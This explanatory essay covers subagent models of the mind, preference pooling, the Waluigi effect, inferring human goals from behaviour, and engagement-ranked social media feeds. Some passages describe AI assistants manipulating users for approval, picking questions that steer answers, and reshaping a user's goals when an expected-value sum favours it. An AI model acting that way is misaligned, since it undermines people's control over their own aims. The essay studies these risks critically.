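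His example is an agent choosing pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent agent would make either swap if paid a penny, but this one refuses, so nobody can drain its money by offering such swaps.

A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and the committee accepted a swap only if it made neither member worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite.

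The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of committee members needed to represent them. Each member scores every option, and the agent prefers *B* to *A* exactly when *B* scores at least as high with every member and higher with at least one. The four pizzas need two scores each: (0, 0) for plain, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. If a third topping follows the same pattern, there are eight pizzas and the committee needs three members. An agent that can rank everything needs only one member, whose scores are an ordinary utility function.

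If each of the teacher's modules had a veto, she would never change her plan, because every move from one of her four evenings to another lowers some module's score. If she turned on the television when she got home, she would watch until bedtime, although that evening has the lowest total score and would lose every majority vote. If she began at her desk, she would write. A veto committee could therefore explain why she nearly always watches. An observer could test this explanation by changing what she does first, which should change how she spends the evening.

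However, her choices would not show how many modules she has. Two members with exactly opposite rankings would also block every change, so the order dimension here is two, not three. The order dimension is the number of members needed to reproduce the behaviour, whatever produces it. Some of Wentworth's readers objected on these grounds that an agent may fail to rank two options because it lacks information or time to think, even if it contains nothing like a committee. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution would find efficient behaviour more easily by rearranging subagents than by adjusting some other design that only behaved like a committee.

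Wentworth also used committees to explain preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An observer who records only her present city will think she contradicts herself. Her preferences are consistent if the observer treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. Similarly, what a market buys and sells depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. The traders will not give their wealth away, so the market as a whole never chooses one distribution over another.

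Wentworth's argument covers only choices without uncertainty. For choices under uncertainty, Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from a standard set of axioms and removes the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of options. A convex set of expected utilities, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members, then replaces the single expected utility. In these expected utilities, the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs.

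### Why the members might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. Nate Soares persuaded him in a conversation that *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells, and Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), set out the resulting argument. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
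|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and can stay stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Treating each missing preference as indifference does not help. If they were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, and between anchovy and pepperoni, they would have to be indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni.

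They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they have mushroom, someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, nothing changes, and the average utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If each gives up the relevant veto, they end with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

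The agreement may need a random element. If they get anchovy 80% of the time without an agreement, giving up both vetoes would give them pepperoni 80% of the time and lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2, so he should refuse. Suppose instead that John gives up his veto, and David draws lots beforehand so that he gives up his with probability ¼. They still get anchovy 80% of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining 20%. David's average rises to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

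Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case in which the committee prefers *B* to *A* but cannot compare *C* with either. The members then have a reason to sign another agreement, and they continue to have one until a single utility function describes the committee's choices. If the argument works, a collection of modules that can make binding agreements will tend to acquire a single set of values.

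Wentworth and Lorell point out gaps in their argument. The members think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. A member who thought ahead when trading might accept a bad pizza to exchange it for a better one later. The members also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find odds that suit them both.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. He proposed that it may choose freely between options it cannot rank, as long as it looks ahead and avoids ending up with something worse than it could have had. An agent with mushroom that expects offers of anchovy and then pepperoni will accept at least the first, so that it isn't left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. It may then keep the anchovy or trade it for the pepperoni, since it has no preference between them.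 An agent that cannot look ahead may keep the mushroom, but it will not know what it missed and so has no reason to change. Sami Petersen later developed a formal defence of incomplete preferences along these lines, for decision problems of any size.

Wentworth and Lorell had allowed that an outside influence, such as a designer, evolution or training, could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepted this, but in that case the pressure to complete the preferences comes from whatever shapes the agent, and an intelligent agent need not turn itself into a utility maximiser. Another reader doubted that Thornley's proposal keeps preferences incomplete for long, since each free choice rules out some later ones and so adds to the agent's ranking.

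In some conflicts, the parties also have nothing to trade. If a rescue boat can save only one of two people on an island, neither has an obvious reason to agree to the other's rescue. Irreversible choices within one life, such as whether to have children, may be more like this than like choosing a pizza for the evening.

Much depends on whether the teacher's modules can bind themselves to an agreement. John and David can sign a contract, but nothing obvious would make her rest module keep a promise at eight o'clock. An if-then plan may be the closest she can get to a contract, because with it she decides at lunchtime what she will do at her desk that evening. Without some way to commit herself, she could stay incomplete for years.

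### Bids, habits and protectors

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on the mind as a collection of subagents, asks how people still manage to be fairly coherent. He calls people coherent if they switch to a better strategy for their goals when they become aware of one. For example, someone who learns that doing her chores in a different order saves time usually changes the order.

Sotala builds on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many brain systems send them bids for and against an action, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals. A hungry person keeps eating until she sees a predator, and then the bid to run suppresses the bid to eat. Bids grow stronger when a system expects a larger benefit or its concern is more urgent, and experience changes how much weight each bid gets. The outcome can approximate an expected-utility calculation,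 although no part of the brain performs one. A new behaviour wins if the mind as a whole rates it as probably better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and the person has enough time and energy to try it.

The subagents that block new behaviour have something close to a veto. Sotala calls them protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. He describes a man, Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for things. When that fails too, a third produces exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. Each later protector deals with a problem the previous one left, and Eric experiences the result as failing to do what he sincerely promised.

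On this account, a mind becomes coherent piece by piece, and how coherent it is depends on its history. The account's model of competing bids comes from neuroscience, but its claims about protectors rest mainly on therapists' practice and introspection. One reader suggested that apparent subagents might only be the effects of conflicting beliefs and goals within a single process. Sotala thought this plausible and did not know how to test it against his own view.

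### Agents as probability distributions

Voting, bargaining and bidding all start with members that have preferences over outcomes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, instead represent an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and treat a high probability as a sign that the agent favours that outcome. They are thinking of language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

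An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the training text. If *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ are the members' distributions and the weights *β*₁, …, *β*ₙ add up to 1, logarithmic pooling gives the whole agent the distribution

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*

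where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turning the result back into probabilities. A member that gives an outcome almost no probability can nearly veto it. Linear pooling instead averages the probabilities themselves:

*P*(*o*) = *β*₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + *β*ₙ*P*ₙ(*o*)

This has the same effect as picking one member at random, with the weights as odds, and letting it choose alone.

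Either rule always produces a whole agent, so Lee and colleagues ask whether the members gain from belonging to it. A member gains if it assigns a higher average log probability to the outcomes the pool produces than to those it produces alone.

Consider two members with equal weights and three outcomes. The first member assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second assigns 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. Before dividing by *Z*, the logarithmic pool gives the shared favourite √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90 and each of the others √(0.07 × 0.03) ≈ 0.046. These add up to 0.992, so dividing by *Z* raises the favourite to about 0.908. Each member's expected log score rises from about −0.386 to −0.381. Both gain because they agree about the favourite, and logarithmic pooling lowers the combined probability of the two outcomes they disagree about. The linear pool leaves the favourite at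 0.90 and gives the other two 0.05 each, which lowers both members' scores to about −0.403.

With only two outcomes, two members cannot both gain from pooling. Suppose one gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.786. The less confident member's score rises from −0.673 to −0.598, but the more confident member's falls from −0.325 to −0.575. Changing the weights does not help, because the pooled probability always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and any value below 0.9 lowers the more confident member's score. If the members favour different outcomes, both scores fall.

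Lee and colleagues prove that the results in these examples hold generally. When there are only two outcomes, no weights let one of two members with different beliefs gain without the other losing. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member of some groups, but for other groups no weights achieve this. Linear pooling never lets one member gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are.

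The linear result has a short proof. When member *j* is choosing, no member's average log score can be higher than *j*'s own, because no other distribution has a higher average score on outcomes drawn from *j*'s distribution. Each member's score, averaged over all the choosers, is therefore at most the weighted average of the scores members get alone. Any member that scores above that average alone must lose by joining, and if they all score the same alone, none can gain.

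These theorems apply to goals only to the extent that a member's probabilities represent what it wants. A forecaster can give rain a probability of 0.9 without wanting rain. Treating probabilities as preferences is more natural for a language model, since its probabilities determine which token it produces, but a token is not the same as an outcome in the world. The measure of welfare also has odd consequences. A member that gives every outcome the same probability has the same welfare whatever happens. A member with a favourite outcome would always have higher welfare if that outcome were certain, even though the member itself gives it a probability below 1.

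An agent can also benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, as Lee and colleagues show. For instance, a person could benefit from joining an organisation while the part of her that wants sleep does badly.

### Helpful and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect. Users had reported that training a language model to have a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, could make it easier to elicit the opposite trait. Cleo Nardo popularised the effect's name, which comes from the villainous double of the video-game hero Luigi, in 2023. In the theory, helpful and antagonistic personas are members of a logarithmic pool.

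A pool might contain a helpful persona, an antagonistic persona that is its exact opposite, and a neutral member that treats all outcomes alike, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The neutral member has no effect on which outcomes the pool favours, and the two personas partly cancel, so the pool's behaviour depends on the difference 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If someone raises the helpful persona's weight to 0.4 without changing the pool's behaviour, the antagonistic persona's weight must double to 0.2 and the neutral member's must fall to 0.4.

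The theorem makes this general for small changes. Let *δ* be the increase in the helpful persona's weight, *h* the strength of its preferences and *ε* the largest change allowed in the pool's behaviour. Leaving out a remainder that shrinks faster than the change in weights,

increase in opposing weight ≥ *δh*² − *εh* − decrease in supporting weight

where each member counts in proportion to how far its preferences oppose or support those of the helpful persona.

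Because of the last term, the antagonist need not grow at all if the pool contains a second helpful persona with the same preferences, since the first can gain weight at the second's expense. Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which the antagonist must grow, but it assumes that no supporting or neutral member loses weight. That assumption cannot be met when the weights add up to 1, because other members must lose the weight that the two personas gain. The conclusion does hold if, as in the example, all the lost weight comes from neutral members.

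The theorem depends just as much on behaviour staying nearly fixed. Once *ε* is at least *δh*, it no longer implies that any opposing weight must grow. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, but they train it for helpfulness because they want its behaviour to change. If they allow enough change, the helpful persona can gain weight while the antagonist loses it.

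A second theorem suggests that deliberately bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a bad outcome by more, for the same small change in behaviour, than strengthening the helpful persona alone. This is because the antagonistic persona gives the developer another direction in which to adjust the model. If existing adjustments can reduce the probability by 0.3 per unit of change and an independent new one by 0.4, the best combination reduces it by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 per unit. But any new adjustment that affects the bad outcome would help in the same way, whether or not it involves an antagonistic persona. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks and dangers of bringing the persona out.

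Lee and colleagues support these results with proofs, not experiments on trained models. They cite informal reports for the effect itself, and they say that their personas are names for parts of a mathematical model, which need not match anything researchers could find inside a real AI model. Such a match would be hard to establish from behaviour, because they also prove that any distribution *P* can be split into any number of different members. For two members with equal weights, one can choose almost any *P*₁ and make *P*₂ proportional to *P*²/*P*₁, and the two will pool to exactly *P*. A model's outputs are therefore as consistent with countless other pairs as with a helpful persona held back by an antagonistic one.

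### Comparing a desire with an agent that has no single ranking

Suppose the teacher's modules decide by majority, and she says that she most wants to write. She chooses writing over the split evening and over television, as her claim implies, but she chooses the writers' group over writing. An observer can count the disagreements between her claim and her choices, but since no evening ranks highest for her, he cannot say how far writing is from the top.

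If each module has a veto, comparing her desire to write with her behaviour requires specifying where she starts. The two agree on evenings when she starts at the desk and disagree on evenings when she starts on the sofa. Someone who averaged the two kinds of evening would conclude that she half wants to write, which isn't true of either kind.

Pooled value can sometimes rank two options even if nobody knows the right weights. If manuscript and standing count equally, the split evening beats television unless rest counts more than 2⅓ times as much as each of them. An observer who is confident that rest matters less than that can conclude that she watches too much television by her modules' own standards. It doesn't follow that she should write all evening, since that option comes third at equal weights.

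Some choices are mistakes whatever weights the modules are given. Suppose she spends an evening scrolling through her phone, which scores 0 for the manuscript, 3 for rest and 0 for standing. The split evening, with an hour of writing and then the series, scores 6, 7 and 1, which is higher for every module. If she says she would rather have spent the evening that way, her preference is consistent with all her modules' scores, and the mistake was in how her arbiter reached its decision.

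## Which part of a person an AI system should serve

An AI assistant would learn different goals from the schoolteacher's requests than from a record of her evenings, because different modules are in control when she speaks and when she acts. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, often assume that each person has a single utility function for a system to discover. A modular person may not have one, so somebody has to decide what the system should serve.

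### Four meanings of "what she wants"

In 2018 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit sketched a mind made of many subprograms. Each tracks some quantity, such as hunger or social status, and pushes the person to act when that quantity is too high or too low. Kulveit thought a picture of this kind was about 80% likely to be right, but warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience. If people are built this way, aligning an AI system with a person could mean at least four things.

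The system could follow the mind's output without asking it anything. For example, the assistant draws up a plan for the evening, and the teacher accepts or rejects it. Kulveit included approval-based proposals in this group. Only the result of her internal bargaining reaches the assistant, so a module that narrowly loses has no more influence than one that was never interested. A very capable system that works for approval might also learn to get it by manipulating her.

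Alternatively, the system could ask questions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it starts out unsure what the person wants and finds out by working with her. One of Kulveit's readers gave the example of someone who drinks coffee. A system that only infers a reward from her behavior may learn to drink coffee itself, whereas a cooperative one learns to help her make it. But a question can appeal to one module more than another, so the choice of questions partly determines the answers.

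Suppose each question triples the weight of the module it appeals to, and the teacher then names the evening with the highest weighted sum. The module scores used earlier give these totals.

| Question | Write all evening | Write, then watch | Watch all evening | Writers' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would move the book forward? | 32 | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| What would help after such a long day? | 12 | 28 | 30 | 17 |
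| What would you like to tell your friends about? | 16 | 16 | 10 | 33 |

She sincerely gives three different answers, but none is the split evening, which has the highest total when the modules count equally. An assistant rewarded for satisfying her stated wishes has an incentive to ask about her long day, because television is the easiest of the three to provide.

In a 1983 survey study cited in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Kulveit suspected that asking people questions or asking for their approval mainly reaches the part of the mind that talks, which spends much of its effort on other people's rules and opinions. A system that learned only from that part might mistake the norms of a person's town for her own values.

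A system could avoid that by aligning with the whole mind, including the way its parts bargain. Kulveit's example is a large neural network trained on a lot of human data to predict what a person would want. Such a network would give her need for rest as much weight as it has in her life. But it would also learn the arbiter's mistakes. If the network learned from the agent whose selfish forecasts kept that agent at its starting point, it would recommend staying there. Kulveit's own concern was what happens when the system works out what she would want with more time or ability to think. An extra hour of thought may strengthen the case for chapter six but not the case for rest, which would shift the balance between the modules. Even if every module gained equally, the bargaining could end differently. Two modules that had been too weak to block each other's plans might each gain a veto, and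 then she would never change her plans.

Finally, the system could try to do what she wants it to do and work out for itself what that means. Kulveit hoped that this process would settle on some part of her in a self-consistent way, but saw no guarantee that it could settle in only one place. If an assistant serves the teacher's ambition, then after a month of its reminders she may think of herself as a writer and be glad that it pushes her. If it protects her rest instead, then after a month she may be glad that nothing nags her. In both cases the assistant is doing what she wants it to do, but the result depends on which part of her it served first.

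A fair division among the modules of a mind needs weights and a common scale, which the modules' scores do not supply. This is a problem for one reader's view that a mind made of agents with their own utility functions would be good news, because a system would only have to divide things fairly among them. Kulveit's own reasons for optimism were that the parts agree on a good deal, such as not dying horribly, and that people act more like single agents in narrow matters. For example, somebody trading shares for money tends to be consistent, but may trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates from one week to the next.

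### The same acts from opposite goals

If what people say depends on the question, it is tempting to ignore their words and infer their goals from behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues did for people walking among obstacles. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot settle what those goals are. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns that reward into a policy and contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. So

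policy = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees the policy and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Suppose the teacher watches television on ordinary weekdays and writes on the night before a deadline. This behavior fits an account in which she is perfectly rational and picks the action with the highest reward. It also fits one in which every reward has the opposite sign and she is perfectly anti-rational, picking the action with the lowest reward.

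| Evening | *R*: write | *R*: watch | Highest *R* | −*R*: write | −*R*: watch | Lowest −*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | 0.2 | 0.7 | Watch | −0.2 | −0.7 | Watch |
| Before a deadline | 0.9 | 0.3 | Write | −0.9 | −0.3 | Write |

The two accounts always predict the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot show which account is right. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. If the planner produces the teacher's policy whatever the reward is, for example, that policy is consistent even with the teacher wanting nothing.

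An assistant that made this mistake, maximising *R* for someone who wanted −*R*, would do her as much harm as it could. More generally, whatever an observer in this position does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen would make it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Turning the rational teacher into the anti-rational one takes only two added minus signs, so the programs are almost equally long. The account in which she wants nothing is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond a description of what she does. A sensible account has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.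 For instance, researchers have found that people offer more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and that this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the result about minus signs, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjectured that every sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, and supported this with arguments of this kind.

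Nobody thinks the teacher is anti-rational, but the same ambiguity affects accounts that people do argue about. Caplan's drinker prefers drink and has a good planner, while Alexander's prefers sobriety but has a planner that keeps defeating that preference. The free Saturday that seemed to distinguish a tired writer from a false report is also ambiguous. If the teacher writes when she is rested, she may always want to write but plan badly when tired, or tiredness may change what she wants. The observer can't choose between these explanations without first deciding whether tiredness belongs in *p* or in *R*.

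Kulveit would add that the division itself may be wrong. In his model, motives work through the same mechanism as predictions, so a person who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure. An observer would find it hard to tell whether such a person has a bad planner, a strange reward or a false belief.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption: a claim about what counts as reasonable behaviour, or about which goals people are likely to have, that no observation of behaviour can supply. The usual one in machine learning is that people are roughly rational but make random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to

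exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

where *U* is expected utility. If *β* is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows she chooses the best option more reliably. Requiring *β* to be positive rules out the anti-rational teacher, who would need a negative one.

The assumption works poorly when errors are systematic. If the teacher watches television on nine evenings out of ten, the formula assigns watching ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more units of utility than writing when *β* is 1. Even if she wanted to write on those nine evenings and failed in the same way each time, the system would count each failure as further evidence that she wanted television.

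Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time, attention and computing power. This makes some mistakes more likely than others. For example, habits save the effort of planning, so people sometimes keep to them when they should have changed their plans. A system that assumes this can infer a goal from a failed attempt to reach it, and give more weight to decisions that a person thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Such a system would probably favour the teacher's lunchtime plan over her eight o'clock choice. Whether it should depends as much on her values as on her computing power, since her need for rest can be real even if she doesn't deliberate about it.

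Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is stronger. Or she may want Bob to enjoy a big win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

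People judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. A system could perhaps learn those assumptions by asking people whom they consider irrational, and when. But these judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer therefore has to decide whose judgements count. If she fits the standard formula without considering this, she makes an assumption on the teacher's behalf without asking the teacher.

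A system that correctly understands someone's goals may still treat her badly, because it can change her as well as help her. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that the teacher wants to write her book. Judged by that goal, leaving her alone is worth 10. The assistant could instead make her into someone who chases an easy goal, which would be worth 100 if the new goal counted as hers and 6 if the book was still what counted. If the assistant gives the new goal a 5% chance of counting, changing her has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so it changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding a person's reward function, and see a mild form of it in manipulative advertising. They point out that an assistant would also gain by making her perfectly efficient at pursuing her own goals, whether or not she agreed, and their mathematics does not represent her interest in deciding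 for herself.

### A feed for two selves

Social media companies have been inferring people's goals from their behaviour for years. Their software predicts which posts a person will click on, answer or linger over, and puts those first. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

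In their model an impulsive self and a reflective self look at the same feed. The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item, and could get *W* by spending the time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. Once it loses interest it would like to leave, but after any item there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self has already gone on to the next one. The reflective self therefore enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and then sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) that are worth nothing to it. Its expected gain from a visit is

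(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

and if this is negative it stays away altogether. The company observes the length of the visit but not the gain.

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, and the company starts with a feed that has no pull on the impulsive self. It then tries two changes.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Gain to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.900 | 10 | 5 |
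| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.900 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from 10 items to 14. One nearly eliminates the gain and the other raises it by 40%, so the company can't distinguish them by average visit length. If the company keeps making the feed harder to put down, visits grow to 15 items, where *p* is 5/6 and the gain is zero. Beyond that, the person quits, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

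Content that appeals to impulse need not be bad. If posts that are harder to put down are also more enjoyable, so that *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the gain rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when *p* is 0.5 and visits last 11 items, then falls to zero as visits approach 19 items. The company in the model only wants to make its users happy, but if it maximises engagement, it will lengthen visits past the point where the gain peaks, and nothing in its data will show this.

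Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Caplan would presumably disagree. The model also gives the reflective self more control than many people seem to have. That self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts what will happen, so no visit makes the person worse off on average. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some appeared happier. If visits had been making those people worse off, either they misjudged what a visit would be like, or they opened the app on impulse as well as staying on it on impulse.

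### What users click on and what they say they want

The model shows how engagement and welfare could diverge but does not measure whether they do. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, what emotions it expressed and aroused, whether it was political, and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. According to the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), people could take part up to four times, giving 1,730 responses, and on average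 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17. Overall, readers said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. So people's use of the site did conflict with what they said they wanted, but only modestly and mainly about politics.

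Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's, and it contained less political hostility.

A drawback of ranking tweets by what people said they wanted was that the feed became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because people had screened out attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. It did not differ significantly from Twitter's ranking in its effect on how readers felt about either side.

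The comparison has limits. Milli and colleagues had not planned this third feed in advance, and they could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. Nobody used the feed, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept using it or been glad of it a month later. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

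In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. People then saw much less of this hostility, without seeing more tweets from their own side. Only three scores were possible, so there were many ties, and users' answers gave no basis for breaking them. The improvement came from a value that the researchers added, which may be a good one but which users had not asked for.

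Behaviour, like speech, is not a single thing. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, the ones that X's ranking promoted went slightly against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

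One reason may be the behaviour the ranking learns from. Both Democrats and Republicans liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of their actions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted as much as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. So a company that ranks by behaviour also chooses which part of a person to listen to, much as an interviewer does by choosing a question. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people for this part of their study, and they say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

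### Reports, behaviour, reflection or a role

The choice of target often makes no difference. The split evening is better than an evening on her phone by every module's standard, so an assistant that suggests it serves her on any account of what she wants. The choice matters when the modules rank the options differently.

Reports and approval let a person take part in setting the goal. The teacher can explain that she wants to finish the book before her mother dies, which no record of her evenings would reveal, and she can correct an assistant that has misunderstood her. Developers already use approval to train language models. People compare two answers, and a reward model fitted to their comparisons guides the training. Reports can also help companies keep users. According to Milli and colleagues, a group of 18 experts from seven content platforms agreed that using surveys about individual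 posts in ranking can improve user retention. But people are unreliable about some of their motives, their answers depend on the question, and a system that relies on reports will miss needs that go unreported. Even an accurate report may ask for something the person would not defend, as in the example of the feed with fewer opponents in it.

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than what people say they want, because saying something commits a person to little and people tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. Relying on behaviour also takes account of needs that a person is too proud or too busy to mention. A teacher who says she will write every night but never does may be exhausted, and an assistant that believes only her words could make that worse. But a record of behaviour includes every lapse and every response to a cue, and Armstrong and Mindermann's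 theorem implies that the record cannot distinguish these from goals without an added assumption. Behaviour is most trustworthy for choices that people make slowly and seldom, such as whom to follow, and least trustworthy for the quick reactions that companies find easiest to collect.

A compromise is to serve what the person would endorse after reflection. She would hear the relevant facts, think about her rest as well as her book, and decide how she wants to spend her evenings. This deals with hasty answers and lapses, and it can take the silent modules into account if she thinks of them. But nobody has said precisely what the reflection should consist of. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the philosophers' proposals as underdefined and disputed, including John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they fit together.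 The result could depend on which facts she heard first and who presented them, so an assistant that guided her reflection would have the same power as one that chose her questions.

Reflection may not remove prejudice either. Milli and colleagues contrast their results from Twitter with a study of Facebook, in which engagement ranking showed people more from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference favoured people's own political side. People may therefore favour their own side in politics deliberately as well as by reflex. A survey question takes seconds to answer, so neither study measures what hours of reflection would do.

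Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating any person's preferences as the final target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and that some values have no common measure. For example, someone may be unable to rank poverty in a democracy against comfort in a country without political freedom. They model a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several standards, trades those standards off where she can, and then acts. This model resembles a set of modules with an arbiter that sometimes leaves the options unranked. Because the trade-offs change with context, they propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a general assistant would follow the norms for a good assistant, as a doctor follows the norms for a good doctor.

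This has an advantage where the other targets are most dangerous. A good assistant does not change its employer's goals to make them easier to satisfy, and does not choose its questions to get the most convenient answer. It can follow those rules without a theory of what the teacher wants most. People can also state the rules in public, argue about them and check whether a system follows them.

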